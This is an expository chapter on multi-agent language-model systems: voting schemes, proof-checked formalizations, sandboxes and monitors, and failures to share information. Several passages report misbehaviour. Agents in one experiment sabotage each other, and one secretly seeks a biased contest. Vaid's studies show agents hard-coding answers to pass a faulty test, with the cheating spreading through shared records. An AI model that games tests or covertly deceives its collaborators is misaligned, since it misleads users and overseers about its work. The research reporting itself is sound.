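The Towers of Hanoi puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 1,048,575 for twenty. Language models that tried to write out the whole solution usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks, but almost always failed with more.

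Even a low error rate is enough to cause this. A model that gets 99 per cent of its moves right will make its first mistake after about 100 moves on average, and one mistake ruins the solution. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that gives each move to a separate subagent. The subagent sees the rules, the current position, the previous move and a short strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The subagent returns its move and the new position, and the program passes both to the next subagent.

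The subagents aren't given the rest of the history, so the 900,000th move is no harder than the ninth. In tests, adding disks barely changed the error rate per move. Small, cheap models did about as well as more advanced ones, so Meyerson and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini.

Passing on the full position also prevents integration failures like the double-counted Turkey. A Hanoi subagent needs only the result of earlier work, so if every subagent returns the right move and position, the pieces are certain to fit together.

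MAKER discards answers that look muddled instead of repairing them. It rejects any answer that is longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or in the wrong format, including a position that does not contain each of the twenty disks exactly once. About 10 per cent of answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1 per cent of shorter ones. In one long answer, the subagent treated a disk underneath another as free to move. It then found three legal moves where the strategy should have left only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of space.

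### Stopping when one answer leads by k votes

MAKER asks several subagents for the same move and counts identical answers as votes. It stops when one answer has k more votes than any other. If k is 3 and the first three answers match, that answer wins. If the first three votes split two to one, the leading answer wins if it gets the next two votes.

To work out how often this gives the right move, suppose each subagent is right with probability p, and all the wrong subagents give the same answer. This is the worst case, because wrong votes do less harm when they are spread over several answers. If the right answer wins by a + k votes to a, any particular order of those votes has probability p^(a+k) × (1−p)^a. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives an order in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^a × (1−p)^(a+k). The first order is (p/(1−p))^k times as likely as the second.

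Every order in which the right answer wins has a mirror image like this, so the overall odds in favour of the right answer are also (p/(1−p))^k to 1. For p = 0.99 and k = 3, that is 99³, or 970,299 to 1. In general, the probability of getting one step right is

1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k).

A task with s steps succeeds only if every step is right. If the steps are independent and equally hard, the probability of success is the same number multiplied by itself s times:

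(1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)^(−s).

The table shows the results for a million steps when each subagent is right 99 per cent of the time.

| Lead required (k) | Wrong steps expected | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 10,000 | Effectively zero |
| 2 | 102 | Effectively zero |
| 3 | 1.03 | 36% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 99% |

Raising k by one takes about one more answer per step but makes errors 99 times rarer, so very long tasks need only slightly more voting per step than long ones. For a billion steps, a lead of six would be enough for a 99 per cent chance of success.

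Voting works much less well on large pieces. If each subagent had to make 1,000 moves, it would get all of them right only about once in 23,000 attempts, and MAKER would hardly ever get two matching answers. By the paper's cost formula, the whole task would be more than 10,000 times as expensive. This is a strong argument for dividing work finely, at least when the pieces have exact answers.

In the actual run, Meyerson and colleagues set k to 3, because GPT-4.1 mini was more accurate than the 99 per cent in the table. If it made one error in a thousand, the formula would give a 99.9 per cent chance of success. MAKER solved the twenty-disk puzzle without a mistake, and nearly every move needed only the first few votes.

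A short computer program could also have solved the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, and say they wanted to test whether models could reliably carry out a known plan over a very long task. MAKER did not have to find the plan or decide how to divide the work, and many of the difficulties in factored cognition arose in those steps. In a smaller experiment, subagents also voted on how to split multiplication problems. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95 per cent of those with two six-digit numbers.

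This method would be harder to use on the bicycle company's market report. Two good summaries of the main trends would almost never match word for word, so the system could not simply count identical answers. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could decide which answers mean the same thing, but that model could also make mistakes.

### When copies make the same mistake

The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, but a few steps may be especially hard for a model. The next table shows what would happen to the million-step task if almost all the steps were still 99 per cent accurate. In the second row, ten steps are only 60 per cent accurate. In the third, a single step is 40 per cent accurate, and the other 60 per cent of answers are all wrong in the same way.

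| | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step at 99% | 36% | 99% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Ten steps at 60% | 3% | 16% | 84% | 99.7% |
| One step at 40% | 8% | 16% | 2% | 0.03% |

With k at 4, either problem cuts the chance of success from 99 per cent to 16 per cent. More voting solves the problem in the second row, because the model still gives the right answer most often. It makes things worse in the third row, where the most common answer is wrong and asking more copies makes that answer more certain to win.

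Step 10,241 of MAKER's run took 18 votes to settle. The correct move was to put disk 2 on top of disk 13. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but some subagents read one list backwards, thought that disk 14 was on top of its peg when it was at the bottom, and moved disk 13 onto it. These subagents disagreed about where to write disk 13 in the new position, so MAKER counted their answers as two different candidates, which split the votes for the wrong move. Meyerson and colleagues collected more answers afterwards and found that the right one kept pulling ahead, so voting was slow at this step but could still reach the right answer.

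A trial run could easily have missed this step. Meyerson and colleagues had tested 10,000 random steps twice beforehand and found none that the model got wrong both times, but that sample covered only about 1 per cent of the steps and so had about a 99 per cent chance of leaving out step 10,241. If errors in the full run had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. The number was much higher when Meyerson and colleagues counted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, and it fell when they discarded those answers.

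Shared errors seem to be much more common on questions that require knowledge or judgment. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Some of that gap may come from giving weaker models a vote. But at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so the vote often failed to select a correct answer that was available.

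Models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 predictions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed on wrong answers more often when they shared a developer or underlying design. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, so better models will not necessarily make voting safer.

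These three studies compared different models. Copies of one model have even more in common, so they probably share misconceptions at least as often. But a model that misreads a list of disks may well read it correctly on the next attempt, while one that has learned a legal rule incorrectly will probably repeat the mistake. The 87 per cent figure therefore can't be applied to Hanoi moves, though it is a reason to doubt that voting would work as well on legal research.

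Developers can look for shared errors by asking the same question many times. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), each model answers every question five times, and the researchers count how often a pair of models gives the same wrong answer. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each vote or using a mixture of models. Rewording might well have helped with step 10,241, where the trouble came from how the prompt presented the disks, but it seems less likely to correct a false belief about the law.

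Meyerson and colleagues also think very small tasks make AI safer, for much the same reasons as supporters of factored cognition. A subagent that is given only a Hanoi position has little to steal and little information about what its work is for, but keeping subagents apart does nothing to stop them from making the same mistakes.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 29,511 pieces

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. It was 129 pages long and relied on a great deal of earlier mathematics. Formalizing such a proof means writing out every step in a language that a computer can check, and mathematicians had expected this to take years. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete version in 11 days, using Lean, a programming language designed for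 such proofs. Anthropic published it in September.

The agents' early attempts failed because they lost track of each other's work. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from the DAPLab group at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026) describes it as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent could break a hard statement into easier ones and prove that the hard one followed from them. Other agents then proved the easier ones or broke them up further. This resembles Hugh's tree of questions, except that Lean also checked the step that combined the answers. Agents could see from the tree which statements were ready to work on.

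Agents usually checked that a new statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. Lean would not have accepted a proof of a false statement, but agents could have wasted days looking for one. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how one agent approved a false statement on the last day, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. That evening, after another agent objected, an agent realised it had approved a different false statement because it had cancelled a multiplication on the wrong side of an equation. Less than three hours earlier, an agent had made the same kind of mistake in its own work and corrected it. Instances of the same model therefore repeated a mistake, but they could also catch it. The extracts were selected, mostly by Claude, so we can't tell from them how often reviewers missed errors.

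At 10 p.m. on 17 August, the platform marked the final theorem as proved. The full proof could still be invalid, because Prove2Me had checked each proof separately, assuming that the smaller statements it relied on were true. If one agent proved statement A by assuming B, and another proved B by assuming A, both proofs would pass even though neither statement had been established. One of the agents told the team to wait for an independent check before announcing that it had formalized the theorem.

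The next morning, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, and a day later it built them into a single Lean project. So the team did check how the pieces of this final theorem fitted together, and Lean could do it exactly. The bicycle company has no similar program to assemble its market report and reject it for counting Turkey twice.

Because the agents worked in isolation, the proof was also very repetitive. When Anthropic asked Claude to assess the result, it reported that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated a statement from another file word for word. About a fifth of all the lines were copies, and one basic result appeared in more than 300 files. The repetitions were correct, so Lean accepted them, but they made the proof harder to read and maintain. When the team updated Lean and its main mathematical library, 19 per cent of the proof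 files needed individual repairs.

### A thousand agents and a shared database

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, November 2026) describes a second formalization, done without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. Anthropic made one agent the lead and the other 999 helpers. It told the lead to divide the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to ask the lead if a task was unclear. Otherwise the agents had to organise themselves. During the run, the system sent the lead 19 automatic messages giving the time left and encouraging it to continue.

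Each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, on its own virtual machine. Anthropic had tried running all the agents on one shared machine, but with about 100 agents, more than half of the runs exhausted the machine's memory, disk space or processing power, and Anthropic had to stop or restart them. To let agents on separate machines coordinate, Anthropic gave them a shared database, where they claimed tasks, exchanged notes and recorded finished work. They submitted their proofs to a common repository, where an automatic grader checked them.

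| | August run, published in September | November run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Text the agents wrote | About 6 billion tokens | About 2 billion tokens |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | One-seventh as long |
| Model | Roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Coordination | Prove2Me and occasional human direction | Database and lead agent |

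The November team was about nine times as fast, but it had many more agents, a newer model and a head start. Anthropic gave it 59 intermediate statements to aim for, the definitions it needed, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 results that the earlier team had already proved. The August agents had to find many of these intermediate statements themselves. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the larger team helped, or whether a database is better than Prove2Me. But 1,000 agents were able to work on one proof without a specialised platform, at least when they had a list of milestones.

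The sandboxes had no internet access, and each agent could reach the outside only through a gateway that passed requests to the model, the repository and the database. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones, checked every command and file edit before it ran and could stop harmful commands. An offline monitor, which can examine what happened without holding up the work, also reviewed all the team's actions.

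### What a proof checker can guarantee

Lean's kernel, the small program at its core that checks proofs, accepts a theorem only if it follows from the axioms by valid steps, regardless of who wrote the proof or how many other agents agreed with it. This removes the main weakness of voting. If all 1,000 agents believed the same false statement, they could waste a lot of time trying to prove it, but a sound kernel would reject every attempt.

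A checker can also pick out a right answer that appears only once, whereas a vote picks the right answer only if it is the most common. If an agent finds a valid proof in only one attempt out of a hundred, Anthropic can let it keep trying, because Lean will reject the other 99. That proof would be unlikely to win a vote. For 98.4 per cent of the Colombian law questions, at least one model gave the right answer, and lawyers could have used it if they had an equally reliable way to test answers.

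The guarantee depends on people checking what Lean has actually accepted. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits described a few lines of code that Lean displayed as a successful proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, although the proof was invalid (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The company had found an operation on text for which Lean's logical definition and its compiled code gave different results. Using both, it could show that an empty piece of text was the same as a non-empty one, and a contradiction like that can be used to prove anything.

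The bogus proof relied on Lean trusting the compiled code, so the fault was outside the kernel. Lean recorded this trust as an extra axiom, which anyone could see by listing the axioms the proof used. Lean's developers fixed the problem within five days. The trick would have failed Anthropic's August check, which allowed only Lean's three standard axioms. Anthropic also ran the proof it was checking through nanoda, a separate version of the kernel written in another programming language, so that a bug in one version would be less likely to let a bad proof through.

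Lean also can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Suppose an agent had accidentally stated Fermat's Last Theorem only for values of n divisible by 4, a much easier case that Fermat himself knew how to prove. Lean would have accepted the proof, and the agent could still have called the file "Fermat's Last Theorem". Other copies of the same model might not notice the mistake if they had misunderstood the task in the same way.

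For the August proof, Anthropic used a tool to compare the final statement with a reference version, and also derived from it the statement in Lean's main mathematical library. The theorem fits on one line, so a person can fairly easily confirm that it is the right statement. The intermediate results need more care because they include versions of several famous theorems that cover only the cases the proof needed. The documentation includes a warning not to cite them as the general theorems. These restrictions do not weaken the final result, but someone who reused one of these versions because of its name could be misled.

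A valid proof is also almost no evidence of how the agents behaved while writing it. A helper could have tried to escape from its sandbox, deleted another agent's notes or used far more computing time than it needed, and still submitted a valid proof. Lean would have accepted it, just as a gauge would pass a gun part made from stolen metal. Anthropic needed the classifier and the monitor to detect such behaviour, and neither had rules as exact as Lean's to apply.

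## Agent teams in which no member holds all the facts

Most agent teams have nothing like Lean to check that their pieces fit together, so they depend much more on members sharing the information the others need.

### Hunting for bugs and building a game

For *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. Each agent had its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic also ran agents that each searched an assigned part of the code without communicating with the others.

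With Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The team therefore found about ten flaws per million tokens and the independent agents about three, but Anthropic had told the independent agents to look only in each project's core code, and roughly half of the team's finds were outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token. Both methods found the same 12 flaws, so the team missed nine of the independent agents' 21, despite using about four times as many tokens.

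The team's agents chose where to look, built their own tools and began to specialise. They could coordinate loosely because an agent that missed a flaw did not spoil the others' work.

Anthropic then gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to write a text-based fantasy browser game. This time the agents had to combine their work. To change shared code, an agent submits a pull request, a proposed change that the team can merge into the main version. Teams of 80 agents using the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but merged only a small fraction, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Teams using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because the agents stayed out of each other's files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their changes. Assigning roles in advance,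 or making one agent the chief executive, made little difference.

All the games were bad. They ran at unplayable speeds, and their screens were incomprehensible. Anthropic partly attributes this to poor taste, so the games are weak evidence about coordination. The share of pull requests merged is better evidence, but it does not show whether the merged code worked, and it is not directly comparable with a count of security flaws.

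A cleaner test gives the same two jobs either to a pair of agents or to one agent working alone. *CooperBench* (2026) did this with more than 600 coding tasks, each requiring two features that could conflict. On average, the success rate was 30 per cent lower when two agents took one feature each than when one agent did both. In *The Specification Gap* (2026), the completeness of the written specification best predicted whether separately written code would work together, but pairs did worse than single agents even with a full specification.

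Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, measured integration failures by running the same tests on each of two changes alone and then on both together, counting only the faults that appeared in the combination. Such a fault can arise when one agent changes what a function returns while another writes code that relies on the old result. In tasks that Xia and colleagues designed to cause such conflicts, using real code from the web framework Django, 97 per cent of runs failed. Only one run failed out of 834 on pairs of changes that Django's developers had merged.

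Xia and colleagues warn that the 97 per cent figure does not estimate how often these failures happen in practice. The figure of one in 834 may be too low for unsupervised agents, because developers had already reviewed those changes and could have removed the conflicts. When an agent got a message describing the other agent's finished change, 82 per cent of the runs recovered, so most of these agents could evidently do the work once told what had changed.

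### Facts that matter only in combination

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in human groups since the 1980s, using exercises called hidden profile tasks. In these tasks, the facts everyone knows favour a wrong choice. Each member also knows something the others do not, and these private facts together show which choice is right.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives the example of four agents who must choose whether to evacuate people to West City, East Town or North Hill. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels ready; that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers; and that North Hill has a school with little privacy and walking trails blocked by a mudslide. On these facts, North Hill looks like the worst of the three.

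Each agent also has one private fact:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A huge fire is blocking the truck.

The river and the dam mean that the bridge is about to flood, and the truck and the fire mean that the tunnel is probably impassable. North Hill is the right answer because people can still drive there. But an agent that knows only about the truck has no reason to think it important until somebody mentions the fire, and nobody tells the agents that they have different information.

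Anthropic gave groups of four agents similar problems about hiring, investment and buying property, each with two options. The agents discussed the options and voted, and the group succeeded if a majority picked the better one. Across 400 episodes per model, groups using Claude Mythos 5 succeeded about 85 per cent of the time. Groups using the other models succeeded 17 to 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than the 50 per cent expected from choosing at random. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

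Anthropic's explanation is that the agent with the private fact must recognise that the fact is decisive, and the others must trust that agent over what looks like a consensus. People in human groups also often fail to volunteer such a fact, or drop it once everyone else seems to agree. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) describes two habits behind this: people bring up shared facts more often than private ones, and they tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

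The consensus is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the three agents who favour West City all relied on the same few facts. An agent that counts votes will therefore side with the majority when it should ask what the fourth agent knows.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern in 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, most of them now old. Across 65 tasks, groups were right 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7 per cent of the time. The tasks were deliberately hard for groups. Li and colleagues generated most of them with GPT-4.1 and kept only those that agents with partial information got right no more than a fifth of the time before discussion. The results show that groups can fail badly at problems a single member could solve with all the facts, but not how often this happens in ordinary work.

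The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models will solve the problem. Anthropic found that scores rose with a model's general ability, but Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well it did in a group.

### Getting the facts into the open

To find out whether agents failed to share facts or failed to reason about them, Li and colleagues made every agent begin by disclosing everything it knew. On 18 tasks, groups using GPT-4.1 rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent correct, and groups using Gemini 2.5 Flash from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent. The agents could reason well enough once they had the facts. Telling GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information brought them to only 47 per cent on a set of three tasks. An agent that summarises the discussion can't include facts that nobody has mentioned, and adding one helped Gemini a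 lot but GPT-4.1 only a little.

Forced disclosure is easy when each agent has one extra sentence to contribute. But a subagent that has read forty web pages can't pass them all on without filling the other agents' contexts, which splitting the work was partly meant to avoid, so someone still has to guess which facts the others will need.

Li and colleagues also tried a less demanding procedure. For two rounds, each agent offers one or two relevant facts and one reason the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarises the best evidence and the remaining uncertainties, and votes. With this procedure, three models' scores rose from between 4 and 17 per cent to between 73 and 80 per cent, although nobody had told the agents that their information differed. The procedure seems promising for a team of subagents because it requires only a few sentences from each.

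Asking one agent to argue against the others is less reliable. It raised GPT-4.1's score on three tasks from 23 to 49 per cent, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89 to 31 per cent.

Human groups had trouble with the same three tasks. Discussion raised their accuracy from 12.5 to 38.5 per cent, and people who had all the facts reached 60.4 per cent. GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts, at 73.3 per cent, but worse when it had to get information from others, where discussion raised its accuracy from 0.8 to 23.3 per cent.

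Developers could try to train agents to trust a lone colleague more, which would help when that colleague has a fact no one else has, but would also make the agents easier to deceive. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to make decisions such as choosing a route from the reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle catch the liar by noticing contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. An agent needs a reason to believe one colleague and doubt another, such as a source it can check.

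### Mistakes that survive discussion

Before most of these experiments, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,642 traces for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* and sorted the failures into 14 types. They attributed 44.2 per cent of failures to system design, 32.3 per cent to misalignment between agents, such as withholding information that another agent needed, and 23.5 per cent to poor checking of the result. In one such case, a team wrote a chess program that compiled but broke the rules of chess. The models were of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation, so the percentages may no longer hold, but the types of failure are still recognisable.

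Later classifications cover what happens between agents in more detail. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes one that divides faulty handoffs into data gaps, referential drift, signal corruption and capability gaps. Double-counting Turkey looks like referential drift, since "Europe" meant different things to different subagents.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, focused on debates, in which several agents answer the same question and revise their answers after reading each other's. They analysed 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer. In 94.9 per cent of these, the agents failed to recover from a mistake, and in 83.4 per cent they reached agreement in a faulty way, often by agreeing too early.

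In a sample of successful debates, 91 per cent also contained at least one error, so mistakes alone did not distinguish the failures. The largest difference was that agents held on to a wrong understanding of the question in 60 per cent of failed debates, compared with 8 per cent of successful ones. A minority with the right answer persuaded the group in 5.8 per cent of all debates and failed to in 13.5 per cent, so a correct minority usually lost, even though these agents were all working on the same question.

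Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures, but giving agents a way to look things up cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent on questions that required combining several facts. Pitre and colleagues tested only open-weight models, some of them very small, so stronger models might recover more often.

### When each agent serves someone different

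The agents in those experiments all had the same goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave each agent a different user to serve and made the users share a limited resource. A single coordinator agent that served all the users did better than these teams in all four settings. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5. Each setting measures success differently, so the rows are not comparable.

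| What the users shared | Measure | Coordinator | Team that could exchange messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Test machines before a software release | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's full calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |
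| A group meal or travel booking | One user's special request honoured | About twice as often as the team | |

With the computing budget, no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. In teams of four using Claude Sonnet 5, 66 per cent of the agents did something during the run, compared with only 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Adding a team lead told to rank jobs by value solved much of this problem, and teams of four and eight then did better than the coordinator.

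The clinic setting also tested how agents handle scattered facts. Sometimes a patient explained in one call why the case was urgent, and sometimes the details arrived over two to five calls, which different agents might take. When one call contained everything, teams using GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 93 per cent of cases and the coordinator in 97 per cent. When the details were scattered, the coordinator succeeded in 93 per cent of cases and the teams in 57 per cent.

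Opus 5's teams lagged behind the coordinator by similar amounts in both conditions, so they had a different problem. For 80 per cent of the patients they failed in the scattered version, some agent had all the facts by the end of the run. Many of these agents had booked the patient for a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. Paliskara and colleagues then told every agent to insist on a same-day visit for urgent patients, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to book before ending the call. The success rate of Opus 5's teams rose from 71 to 95 per cent. The coordinator had achieved 84 per cent without the extra instructions, and might have improved with them too.

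In the meal and travel bookings, the special request reached the agent that placed the order in at least 94 per cent of cases, but it was in that agent's context by the time it ordered in only 47 to 67 per cent. Of Opus 5's failed runs, 73 per cent succeeded when a rule blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46 per cent when Paliskara and colleagues simply ran them again and 47 per cent when only a team lead could place the order. A lead had helped with the computing budget because nobody was setting priorities, but having one didn't address the problem of unread messages.

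These results apply most directly to agents that belong to different people. An orchestrator that sends out subagents for one customer already resembles a team with a lead, and it can give every subagent the same instructions.

### Conflicting assignments

Subagents can still receive instructions that contradict each other. Anthropic asked three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, and did not tell them about one another. All three were following ordinary instructions, but with every model Anthropic tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to interfere with each other's work.

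Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, where all the agents agreed to a settlement. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent winning by force or never settled. The Mythos models often won by force before they made peace, so greater ability did not simply make agents more peaceful.

A truce may not give the users what they asked for. In many peaceful runs, the agents explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. But in several runs with Mythos 5, they held a contest to see which version of the program performed best, and the losers gave up their assignments. One agent's recorded reasoning shows it looking for a test that would seem neutral to the others but favour its own language, which the final agreement did not reveal.

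Researchers at Anthropic simulated a consultancy and a software team whose agents had different roles and a common goal. The teams' solutions were more effective than a single agent's, but less ethical.

### Which jobs are worth splitting

In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer a way to decide whether a job suits subagents. They draw the job as a graph with a point for each step, and join two steps with a line if the agent would do the later one noticeably worse without its record of the earlier one. A line is a bridge edge if removing it would split the graph into two unconnected parts. A bridge edge is a good place to divide the job because only one result has to pass from one part to the other.

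Suppose a job has 100 steps of equal length, and at each step the agent rereads all the earlier ones. In total, it rereads 0 + 1 + … + 99 = 4,950 steps. If a bridge edge divides the job in half, each of two subagents rereads 1,225 steps of its own. The second subagent also rereads one result from the first at each of its 50 steps. The total is then 2,500, about half as much as before.

In the bicycle company's market report, the research on Asia and the research on Europe both feed into the final total, and both depend on whether Turkey is counted in Asia or Europe. If the graph leaves out the decision about Turkey, it has bridge edges, meaning that removing a single line would separate the Asian research from the European. Including the decision adds a second route between them, so removing one line no longer separates them. The orchestrator can still split the work safely if it decides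 about Turkey first and puts the answer in both sets of instructions.

Yuan and colleagues compared a single agent with three existing methods of splitting work and with their own method, which starts a subagent only where it predicts a bridge edge. These are the scores, out of 100, with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| Type of task | One agent | Three existing methods | Splitting at predicted bridge edges |
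|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line work | 76.7 | 67.5 to 71.5 | 75.5 |
| Writing a whole software project | 48.7 | 41.0 to 47.4 | 49.2 |
| Research reports | 51.5 | 48.4 to 54.4 | 55.2 |
| Everyday tasks | 53.6 | 52.7 to 65.9 | 71.8 |

On the two kinds of coding work, the existing methods all did worse than one agent, and even careful splitting gained almost nothing, though it helped with research reports and everyday tasks. The pattern was much the same with a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Yuan and colleagues found fewer bridge edges in the coding tasks, where a late step may depend on many earlier ones. These results agree with *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which compared 260 configurations. Paliskara and colleagues note that coordination lowered accuracy in that comparison on tasks that had to be done in sequence.

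Splitting the work reduced reading by less than the calculation above would suggest. On everyday tasks, splitting at predicted bridge edges used 185 million input tokens, compared with 189 million for one agent. The existing methods used more than either.

The score on everyday tasks peaked at 71.8 with a limit of four agents and fell to 64.0 with a limit of six. These tasks had an average of 2.8 bridge edges, so cutting all of them would split a task into about four pieces. Scores also fell when subagents could start subagents of their own.

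An orchestrator can't see the whole graph before the work begins, so it has to guess where the bridge edges will be. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, wrongly predicting a bridge edge seemed to do more harm than missing a real one. Missing a good place to divide a job may only make the job take longer, but a bad division can leave a subagent waiting for information that never arrives.

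## Cheating that spreads through a shared work record

Many of the teams above would have done better with a shared record of everyone's work, since a subagent can use only what reaches its context. But a shared record also contains whatever teammates did wrong. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments on what happens when one entry shows cheating. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked.

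### A test that correct code fails

Each agent received a programming problem, some visible tests, and a rule against changing the tests or writing code that treated the test inputs as special cases. One of the tests was wrong. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) gives an example from a similar experiment. A function must check whether a year is a leap year, but the faulty test passes only if the function returns "yes" for 1900. Correct code returns "no" and fails. An agent could honestly submit that code anyway or stop and report the faulty test, or it could cheat by adding a line that returns "yes" for 1900.

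In Vaid's team experiments, agents could also open a file containing the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. A program marked code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. On these problems, it therefore rejected correct code and accepted cheats.

Vaid used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna for most of the experiments. Among its agents, 7 per cent cheated when working alone, compared with 33 per cent in the first round of working in teams, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Cheating rose to 30 of 68 among single agents given this sentence and fell to 4 of 68 among team agents not given it.

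Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Part of this gap may exist because teammates worked on the same problem, and some problems are easier to cheat on. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in some records and not in others. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent for gpt-5.6-luna, from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1, and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra.

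### When a reviewer rejects the cheat

Most agents still copied a cheat that the record labelled as rejected. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent.

Vaid then replaced the automatic labels with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the next worker could still read the rejected code in the record. Of the 172 workers who saw those cheats, 59 (34 per cent) went on to cheat. This is about five times the rate for agents working alone, although the two figures come from different experiments.

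The cheating also carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though its record was empty, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39 and 32 per cent. Starting a new subagent for each job may therefore prevent much of the carry-over.

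### Networks of 256 agents

To see how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted correct code.

On the first problem, when the planted honest agents stayed silent, cheating among the other 191 agents rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. By the end, about 57 agents per network were cheating, far more than the planted cheater's six neighbours. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest, so most of the cheating probably spread from one ordinary agent to another.

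On a second problem, however, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule. A planted cheat evidently does not always spread, and two problems are too few to show how often it does.

Honest work could also encourage cheating if it failed and nobody explained why. In another experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none of the agents with an empty record cheated.

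### Warnings from honest agents

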